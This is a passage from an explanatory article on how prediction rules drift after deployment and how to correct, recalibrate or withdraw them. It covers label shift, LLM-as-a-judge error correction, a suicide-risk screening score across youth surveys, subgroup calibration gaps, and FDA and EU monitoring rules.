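A small drop in sensitivity changes the estimate far less here. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 78% and specificity stayed at 90%, the estimate would be 0.97% instead of 1%, because so few patients are sick. For a rare disease, a hospital with limited time should recheck specificity first.

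Covariate shift causes larger errors. In the earlier example where the alarm flagged 34% of patients, the formula would give nearly twice the true base rate, while the average of the uncorrected scores would be right. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) also found, in experiments with covariate shift, that averaging the probabilities beat the standard methods for label shift.

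### Testing the label-shift assumption

A single flagged share can't show that the formula is wrong, because any share between 10% and 80% corresponds to some base rate. Comparing the estimates from two cut-offs can reveal a problem. With the normally distributed scores used earlier, a cut-off of 1.28 flags 80% of sick and 10% of healthy patients, and a cut-off of 2.14 flags 49% and 1.6%. Under label shift, both should give the same base rate. If specificity has fallen because all healthy patients score slightly higher, the first cut-off gives an estimate of 3.8% and the second 2.0%. With 10,000 new patients, and error rates known exactly, that gap is about four standard errors. With 1,000, it could easily be due to chance.

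*Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) extends this to the whole range of scores. Under label shift, the new scores must be a mixture of the old scores of sick patients and the old scores of healthy ones, and the paper's test checks whether any mixing proportion fits. Lipton and colleagues propose a similar check on the inputs. They weight the old cases by the estimated change in each class's frequency and compare them with the new cases. Any remaining difference should be no larger than sampling error.

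The Saerens and Lipton papers both also include tests for whether the base rate has changed. These tests assume label shift, so a significant result is not evidence for that assumption.

Passing a test of the assumption doesn't prove it either. Suppose that 2.9% of healthy patients catch a virus that produces exactly the same scores as the disease. Specificity drops to 88%, but the new scores are still a perfect mixture of the old ones, and every cut-off gives an estimated base rate of 3.8%. Only outcomes can reveal this error, but not many are needed. Doctors would expect about 24 of 100 flagged patients to have the disease, but would find only about 6.

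### Language models as judges

Developers often have one language model grade the answers of another, because human graders are slow and expensive. Such a judge is a yes-or-no classifier. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and the base rate is the accuracy of the model being judged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to the judge's verdicts. In its example, a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% accepts 60% of the answers from a model that is right half the time, and 66% from a model that is right 60% of the time. The raw verdicts make both models look better than they are and shrink the gap between them from 10 points to 6.

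*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark rather than the judge's verdicts. If a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly reports 10% of good answers as failures, a 5% limit on the true failure rate becomes a 13.5% limit on the reported rate.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and set aside 10% of the human votes to measure its error rates. The correction moved the estimated win rates of all six models closer to the true rates. The 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

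The human labels used to correct a judge might give a more precise estimate on their own. Suppose people label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to measure the error rates of the judge in the example. For a model that is right half the time, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 9 points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Grading 200 random answers by hand gives a margin of 7 points. Lee and colleagues examined seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. A judge whose two error rates are equal has to be right more than 85% of the time to have any chance of beating human labels alone.

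### When the judged model changes

The correction is more attractive if developers can measure the judge once and reuse the result for every later model. Lee and colleagues show that this works when only the accuracy of the judged answers changes, which is a case of label shift. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this when it compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with the paper's own method. When the share of good answers differed between the labelled and test data, the correction had an average bias below 0.7 points, while the paper's own method was off by up to 14 points.

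A new model may also make different kinds of mistake, and the judge may be worse at spotting them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions from multiple subjects with known answers. With Mistral Large as judge, J in mathematics was 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's. In biology it was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right biology answers from its wrong ones. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points.

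| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| One correction shared by both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| A separate correction for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered estimate for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

The shared correction made both comparisons worse. It divides the raw difference by J, so it can enlarge a difference but never reverse a wrong sign. Its 95% interval in biology ran from −49 to −19, which would have looked like firm evidence that Gemma was worse. Separate corrections avoided that error, but their interval, from −64 to +53, was too wide to show which model was better. The prediction-powered estimate, which combines each model's own human labels with the judge's verdicts, was the only one to get the sign right in biology, though it made Gemma's lead three times too large.

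Fiedler advises reporting J for each model, along with the difference between them. A clear difference is a good reason not to share a correction, but a small one doesn't guarantee that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the difference in J could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen. Checking J also requires human labels for every new model, which cancels much of the saving from reuse.

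Some users apply measured error rates to new data without checking that the rates still hold. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made a similar point. It measured the judge's sensitivity as 87% and its specificity as 97%, then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs came from two human reviewers, and the labelled set had no pairs of that kind. The paper describes the transfer as plausible but untested. The specificity estimate is based on only 94 pairs that were not similar, of which the judge got 3 wrong, so the false positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If similar pairs are rare, that uncertainty could be larger than the proportion of pairs that are similar.

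A judge that reports no errors is a harder case. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that checked AI agents handling customers' transactions. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known types of error, and in one batch it flagged nothing. The paper argues that nobody can put a limit on the true error rate from such a result without human labels. A judge that misses the most common type of error could flag nothing however many turns in a conversation were faulty. If the judge had instead caught a fifth of all faulty turns, 100 faulty turns in 1,000 should have produced about 20 flags, so a batch with no flags would have put some limit on the error rate.

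## Recalibrating, retraining or withdrawing a rule

When outcomes show that an alarm's errors have become too harmful, somebody has to decide how much of the alarm to change. The smallest repair adjusts the threshold, and the most drastic withdraws the alarm. Larger changes can fix more kinds of fault, but they need more data, and a repair made with too little data can do more harm than the fault.

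It helps to find the cause of the errors before changing the rule. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends retraining only after someone has investigated what went wrong. If flagged patients stay well because doctors treat them, the alarm may not need repair. In the earlier example, treatment cut the rate of illness among flagged patients from 47% to 24%. Recalibrating to those outcomes would lower their scores to 24%, and a hospital with a threshold of 30% would then stop flagging the patients whom treatment was helping.

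### From a new threshold to new weights

If the costs have changed and the scores are still calibrated, the new threshold follows from the cost formula and the hospital needs no new outcomes. If the scores are no longer calibrated, the hospital can try each threshold t on recent cases with known outcomes and keep the one with the lowest

$$C_{FN}\times\text{misses}(t)+C_{FP}\times\text{false alarms}(t)$$

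Recalibration changes the scores themselves. It works on the log odds of a score p, written logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The simplest version adds the same constant to every patient's log odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{new}})=a+\operatorname{logit}(p)$$

This intercept correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, as the correction for a changed base rate does. But the hospital uses outcomes to choose the value of a, making the average corrected score equal the observed rate of illness, so it doesn't have to assume label shift.

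Sometimes the scores are also too extreme or too timid. A second number, the slope, corrects this:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{new}})=a+b\,\operatorname{logit}(p)$$

If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a score of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%. Replacing the straight line with a curve can correct scores that are right for low-risk patients but wrong for high-risk ones.

As long as b is positive, neither correction changes the order of the patients, so neither can improve the AUC. If an input has gained or lost predictive value, only refitting can correct the ranking. Refitting estimates every weight again from new cases:

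$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{\text{new}})=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k$$

| Repair | Fault it can mend | Outcomes it needs |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Changed costs, or a threshold that no longer suits the scores | None if the scores are calibrated, otherwise enough to count misses and false alarms |
| Intercept | Risks too high or too low across the board | Enough positive cases to estimate one number |
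| Intercept and slope | The same, plus scores that are too extreme or too timid | Somewhat more, from patients with a wide range of scores |
| Refitting | A worse ranking | Many positive cases, and a separate set for testing |
| Test-time adaptation | Changed inputs, if the method's assumptions hold | None |
| Fallback or withdrawal | A rule that costs more than doing without it | Enough to compare the two costs |

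### A suicide-risk score in five surveys

The table does not show how many outcomes are enough. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) measured this for one score in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*. They used the 2015, 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023 rounds of the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, a questionnaire for American students in grades 9 to 12. Of the 81,401 students in the samples, 68,682 answered a question about suicide attempts in the past year, and 6,855 of them reported at least one.

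The score is a logistic regression on 14 items, such as bullying, short sleep, alcohol use and feeling sad or hopeless. It leaves out sex, race, sexual identity and direct questions about suicide. Ma and colleagues fitted the score to the 2015 survey using ridge regression, which penalises large weights so that chance patterns in the data have less influence. They then applied it unchanged to the four later surveys.

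| Survey | Students reporting an attempt | AUC | Intercept needed | Reported attempts as a share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.4% | 0.860 | −0.27 | 83% |
| 2019 | 8.9% | 0.856 | −0.12 | 92% |
| 2021 | 10.2% | 0.852 | +0.03 | 102% |
| 2023 | 9.5% | 0.860 | −0.15 | 90% |

In 2015 the AUC was 0.859, so the ranking had hardly changed in eight years. The slope stayed within 0.02 of 1. But the score overestimated the average risk in 2017, 2019 and 2023. The intercept for 2017 multiplies the odds by 0.77, which lowers a predicted risk from 20% to 16%.

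Correcting for the base rate alone would have made the 2023 scores worse. Attempts were more common in 2023 than in 2015 (9.5% against 8.6%), so the correction would have raised everyone's odds by about 12%, when they needed to fall by 14%. Ma and colleagues split the change in the rate into two parts. Students in 2023 reported more of the risk factors, which alone would have raised the rate by 1.9 percentage points (covariate shift). The risk associated with any given set of answers had fallen, which lowered the rate by 1.0 point (concept shift). The two shifts also had opposite effects in 2017 and 2019.

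Ma and colleagues then tested ways to repair the frozen score. For each later survey, they gave every method the same 250 to 4,000 new answers, tested it on students from other sampling areas, and repeated this 50 times. With 250 answers, refitting lowered the AUC by 0.036 to 0.043 compared with the frozen score and worsened the Brier score. Intercept correction beat refitting on both measures in all 50 runs for every survey. Refitting had to estimate at least thirty weights from a sample of 250 students that typically contained only 19 to 27 attempts. Changing the strength of the penalty did not solve this problem. Ma and colleagues did not test a Bayesian update, which would start from the old weights and move away from them only as far as the new data justify.

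The AUC loss of 0.036 to 0.043 slightly overstates how much refitting damaged the ranking. Part of the loss arose because each run divided the students into five groups, repaired the score separately for each and then pooled the results. Pooling also lowered the AUC a little after intercept correction, although an intercept alone can't change a ranking. Comparing the two repairs directly removes most of this effect, and the difference is still large, at 0.028 to 0.038.

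With 1,000 answers, refitting did better but was still usually outperformed. Ma and colleagues called a score closely calibrated if its remaining intercept error was at most 0.10 and its slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. The table shows how often each repair met these criteria.

| Survey | Intercept | Intercept and slope | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
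| 2021 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

Intercept correction reached 92% to 100% with 2,000 answers and 98% to 100% with 4,000.

A school system that corrects its score once, from one sample, should expect larger errors than these. In the pooled results, the errors of five separate corrections partly cancel. For a simple random sample, the standard error of the intercept is roughly

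$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

which for this score comes to about 0.25 with 250 students and 0.12 with 1,000. The faults in 2019 and 2023 were only 0.12 and 0.15. With 250 answers, then, intercept correction was clearly better than refitting, but leaving the score alone may have been better still. In 2021 the frozen score was already closely calibrated, and updating it mostly added error.

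Newer training data did not reliably help either. When Ma and colleagues fitted the score to each survey and applied it to the next, it was closely calibrated in only one of three cases. They cite a study of about 13.1 million later health care visits in which redeveloping suicide-risk models every year had no consistent advantage.

Students reported their attempts and their risk factors at the same time, so the results cannot show whether the score predicts later attempts, and nobody checked the answers against medical records. The survey also changed, so some of the apparent drift may come from who answered and how. Students answered in the autumn in 2021 and on tablets in 2023, and the overall response rate fell from 60% to 35%. The share of sampled students without a usable answer about attempts fell from 20% in 2015 to 4% in 2023. The survey misses adolescents who are not in school,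 and the score has not been tested in a clinic.

The study also didn't specify how harmful each kind of error would be, so its results don't show whether the overestimates were harmful. They were harmless for a school that can follow up only the 10% of students with the highest scores, because an intercept correction would leave the same students on the list. But if a school acts whenever the predicted risk passes a fixed percentage, they would lead it to send too many students for assessment.

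### Updates for everyone and gaps between groups

An intercept correction makes the average score right, but the scores for particular groups can still be wrong. Suppose a hospital has 900 men and 100 women, and 10% of each group are ill. The alarm gives every man a score of 12% and every woman a score of 10%. The average is 11.8%, so the hospital lowers everyone's odds by the same factor until the average is 10%. The men's scores drop to 10.2% and the women's to 8.4%. With a threshold of 9%, the alarm now flags every man and no woman, though both groups have the same risk and the women's scores were originally correct.

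Davis and colleagues looked for effects of this kind in 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities from 2013 to 2023. They trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, on the 2013 cases to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They kept one copy of each model frozen and recalibrated another whenever their monitor, described earlier, signaled that calibration was getting worse for patients as a whole. An update could adjust the intercept, adjust both the intercept and slope, or fit a curve, and the procedure favored small changes. In ten years they recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

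Davis and colleagues then compared men with women and Black patients with White patients every quarter:

| Model and gap | Frozen copy | Recalibrated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, accuracy by sex | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
| Mortality, accuracy by sex | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by sex | Widened | No detectable improvement |
| Pneumonia, accuracy by race | Widened | Still widened, though both groups did better |
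| Readmission, accuracy by race | Stable | Stable |
| Pneumonia, calibration by sex | Narrowed | Stable, and so wider than in the frozen copy |

The last row shows that a gap between groups can narrow without anyone getting better predictions. The frozen pneumonia model became less well calibrated for men and stayed about the same for women, so the gap shrank. Recalibration improved the men's predictions most and the gap remained, but few patients would prefer the frozen model just because its gap was smaller.

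Men accounted for 91% of the operations, so an update fitted to the whole population is fitted mostly to men. A separate correction for women would be possible but slow to estimate. The data include roughly 3,700 operations on women per quarter, and at the overall rate of about 2%, fewer than 90 of them would have led to pneumonia. Corrections for smaller groups would take even longer. Davis and colleagues could not compare other racial groups because the quarterly numbers were too small. They describe the study as exploratory and did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so the individual rows are less certain than the overall finding that one update policy can have opposite effects on different gaps.

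The updates restored the readmission model's accuracy and calibration, but they also reduced its sensitivity to below its original level. The readmission rate had dropped from 9.3% to 7.3%, so recalibration probably lowered the scores and left fewer patients above the threshold. A hospital that recalibrates should therefore check whether the old threshold still gives a tolerable number of misses.

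### When groups have different base rates

The group for which a model performs worse can depend on the measure. In 2013 the readmission model was about 10 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but its sensitivity was 14 points lower for women. Women had fewer readmissions, and a model can easily raise its accuracy by correctly predicting no readmission for patients who won't need it.

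More data would not remove every conflict of this kind. Suppose the running alarm serves one group with a base rate of 10% and another with a base rate of 20%. If its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 90% in both, 47% of flagged patients in the first group are ill, but in the second group

$$\frac{0.8\times0.2}{0.8\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}=67\%$$

are. A score of 47% on every flag is then right for the first group and too low for the second.

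The hospital could require a flag to carry the same risk of illness in both groups, 47%, and the absence of a flag to carry a risk of 2.4%. Because 20% of the second group is ill, the alarm would then have to flag 39% of that group. Its sensitivity there would be 93% and its specificity 74%, so a healthy person in the second group would be more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in the first (26% against 10%).

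Rearranging the formula for the positive predictive value shows that the conflict is general:

$$1-\text{specificity}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times\text{sensitivity}$$

If a rule has the same predictive value and sensitivity in two groups with different base rates, its false-alarm rates must differ between them, unless it never gives a false alarm or never detects a true case. The same arithmetic applies to the earlier shifts, which compared two dates instead of two groups. Equal error rates across groups correspond to label shift, and scores that mean the same thing in both groups correspond to covariate shift.

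Recalibrating each group separately makes a score mean the same thing in every group, but it can't also equalise the error rates, so the hospital has to decide which matters more. If a flag leads to a treatment with serious side effects, patients and doctors need the stated risk to be right. If it leads to an unpleasant investigation, the share of healthy people who go through it may matter more. Either way, the hospital has to record who belongs to which group. The suicide-risk score leaves identity out, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not check its calibration by group.

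### Adapting without outcomes

Recalibration and refitting have to wait for outcomes. Test-time adaptation changes a model using only the inputs it meets in use. One common method adjusts some of the weights until the model is more confident about the new cases, meaning that the average of

$$-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

goes down, where q is the predicted probability. This works if the model's hesitant predictions mostly lean the right way, as they may when pictures have become slightly blurred. If they lean the wrong way, the model becomes surer of its mistakes.

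No method of this type can work for every shift. As an earlier example showed, covariate shift and label shift can produce the same inputs, so an adaptation that gives the right scores after one gives the wrong scores after the other.

Developers can also prepare a model for drift in advance. Drift-Resilient TabPFN is a version of the tabular foundation model TabPFN whose synthetic training tables come from processes that change over time. Nguyen and colleagues, who designed the CALD detector, compared it with the standard model on their collection of shifted datasets, adding a second version of the tissue slides to make 15. On the new data, the drift-adapted model was 1.4 percentage points less accurate on average, and 2.2 points less accurate where the shift was harmful. These were the largest differences among the harmful shifts:

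| Data and change | Standard model, new data | Drift-adapted model, new data |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, photos to drawings and paintings | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| Small photos, newly collected set | 67.0% | 59.2% |
| Birds, usual to unusual backgrounds | 87.1% | 82.3% |
| Tissue slides, new hospital (second version) | 84.0% | 87.0% |
| Forest types, low to high ground | 6.9% | 10.6% |

The smaller gap in the forest result overstates the improvement. The difference in accuracy between old and new ground shrank from 83.5 to 67.1 points, mostly because the adapted model's accuracy on the old ground dropped from 90% to 78%.

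The comparison puts the adapted model at a disadvantage because its designers built it for gradual change over time, while most of these datasets jump between hospitals, regions or image styles. But someone who installs such a model seldom knows in advance which kind of change is coming. The adapted model also had a harmful drop on every dataset where the standard model had one. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a detector should come before the adapter, partly to catch cases in which the adapter causes the problem.

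### Suspending or withdrawing a rule

Withdrawing a rule makes sense when using it, even after the best available repair, leads to greater total losses than doing without it. At a base rate of 1%, the alarm with its best cut-off reduces losses by only 33 units per 1,000 patients compared with flagging nobody. If maintaining and monitoring the alarm uses up more than that, the hospital should switch it off. The comparison also has to count any illnesses that the alarm prevents by prompting treatment, because its measured performance doesn't include them.

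There are steps between repairing a rule and removing it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists restriction as one of them. A hospital might keep an alarm on the wards where it still works and turn it off in intensive care. Another step is a fallback, which replaces the rule with something simpler, such as an older version, a checklist or a nurse's judgement, while someone investigates. Switching is easier if the hospital chose the fallback beforehand and staff still know how to use it.

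*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, suspending a tool when safety is at risk, and planning how to return to the previous version after a bad update. It also suggests retesting a tool, where warranted, before switching it back on after a change of scanner, staining method or software. The review cites Vela and colleagues, who found that performance worsened over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but it warns against reading this figure as the share of pathology tools that will deteriorate.

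If nobody can monitor a rule, its permission to operate could expire. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) proposed "sunset" clauses, under which a system gets a short licence and must pass validation again to stay in use. A sunset clause limits how long an undetected fault can last, but if nobody pays for the new validation, it also removes rules that still work.

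### Who may change or stop a rule

A hospital that buys an alarm usually can't refit it, because the manufacturer controls the weights. The hospital may be able to change the threshold, and it can stop using the alarm, as the University of Michigan did in April 2020. So the people who see the errors first often have only the mildest and most drastic options.

Stanford Health Care uses a framework that assigns these decisions beforehand. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, divide monitoring into three parts. Integrity covers whether the software is running properly and whether changes to other hospital systems have disturbed it. Performance covers whether it stays accurate as medical practice changes. Impact covers whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. Each system's plan states what to measure, when to review it, and who must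 act on a change and how. The hospital uses the results in deciding whether to update, modify or decommission a system. Impact matters most for withdrawal, since an accurate alarm may still help nobody. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the work is costly for hospitals with few resources, and that departments may disagree about what counts as success.

Most of the American institutions and research groups interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* described improvised monitoring. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier the hospital had no monitoring, and that it then settled on a yearly check as better than nothing. Manufacturers have not made up for this lack of monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues,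 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers monitoring after a system goes on the market. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes a way to put the law into practice, in which this monitoring would include false positives and negatives, results by subgroup and how often physicians override the algorithm. It advises providers and hospitals to specify in their purchase contracts who monitors what. A hospital that builds its own device under the exemption in Article 5(5) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation is both maker and user. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* treats monitoring and eventual decommissioning as one step of such a project, with a key role for the management board and the system's owner.

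US rules on planned changes are more developed than those on monitoring. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission. For instance, the maker of an alarm could plan to re-estimate the intercept every year from 2,000 recent cases and release the result only if it passed a test on 2,000 others. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission.

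The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 states that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring a device's performance after it goes on sale, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. Later that year, the FDA asked in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) how people detect drift in practice, what should trigger a closer evaluation and how they respond when performance gets worse. The request, which was open for comment until 1 December 2025, announced no policy and stated that it was neither draft nor final guidance.

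In August 2026 the FDA published another discussion document, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not guidance either. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, the regulatory consultant Lenz (2026) lists the document's ideas for monitoring, which include periodic tests on standard datasets, clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs and checks for declining performance. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has suggested this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it. She adds that some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

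The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The priorities that the FDA published on 1 October 2026 for the next twelve months include finalising the January 2025 draft and writing a first draft of guidance on generative AI (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).
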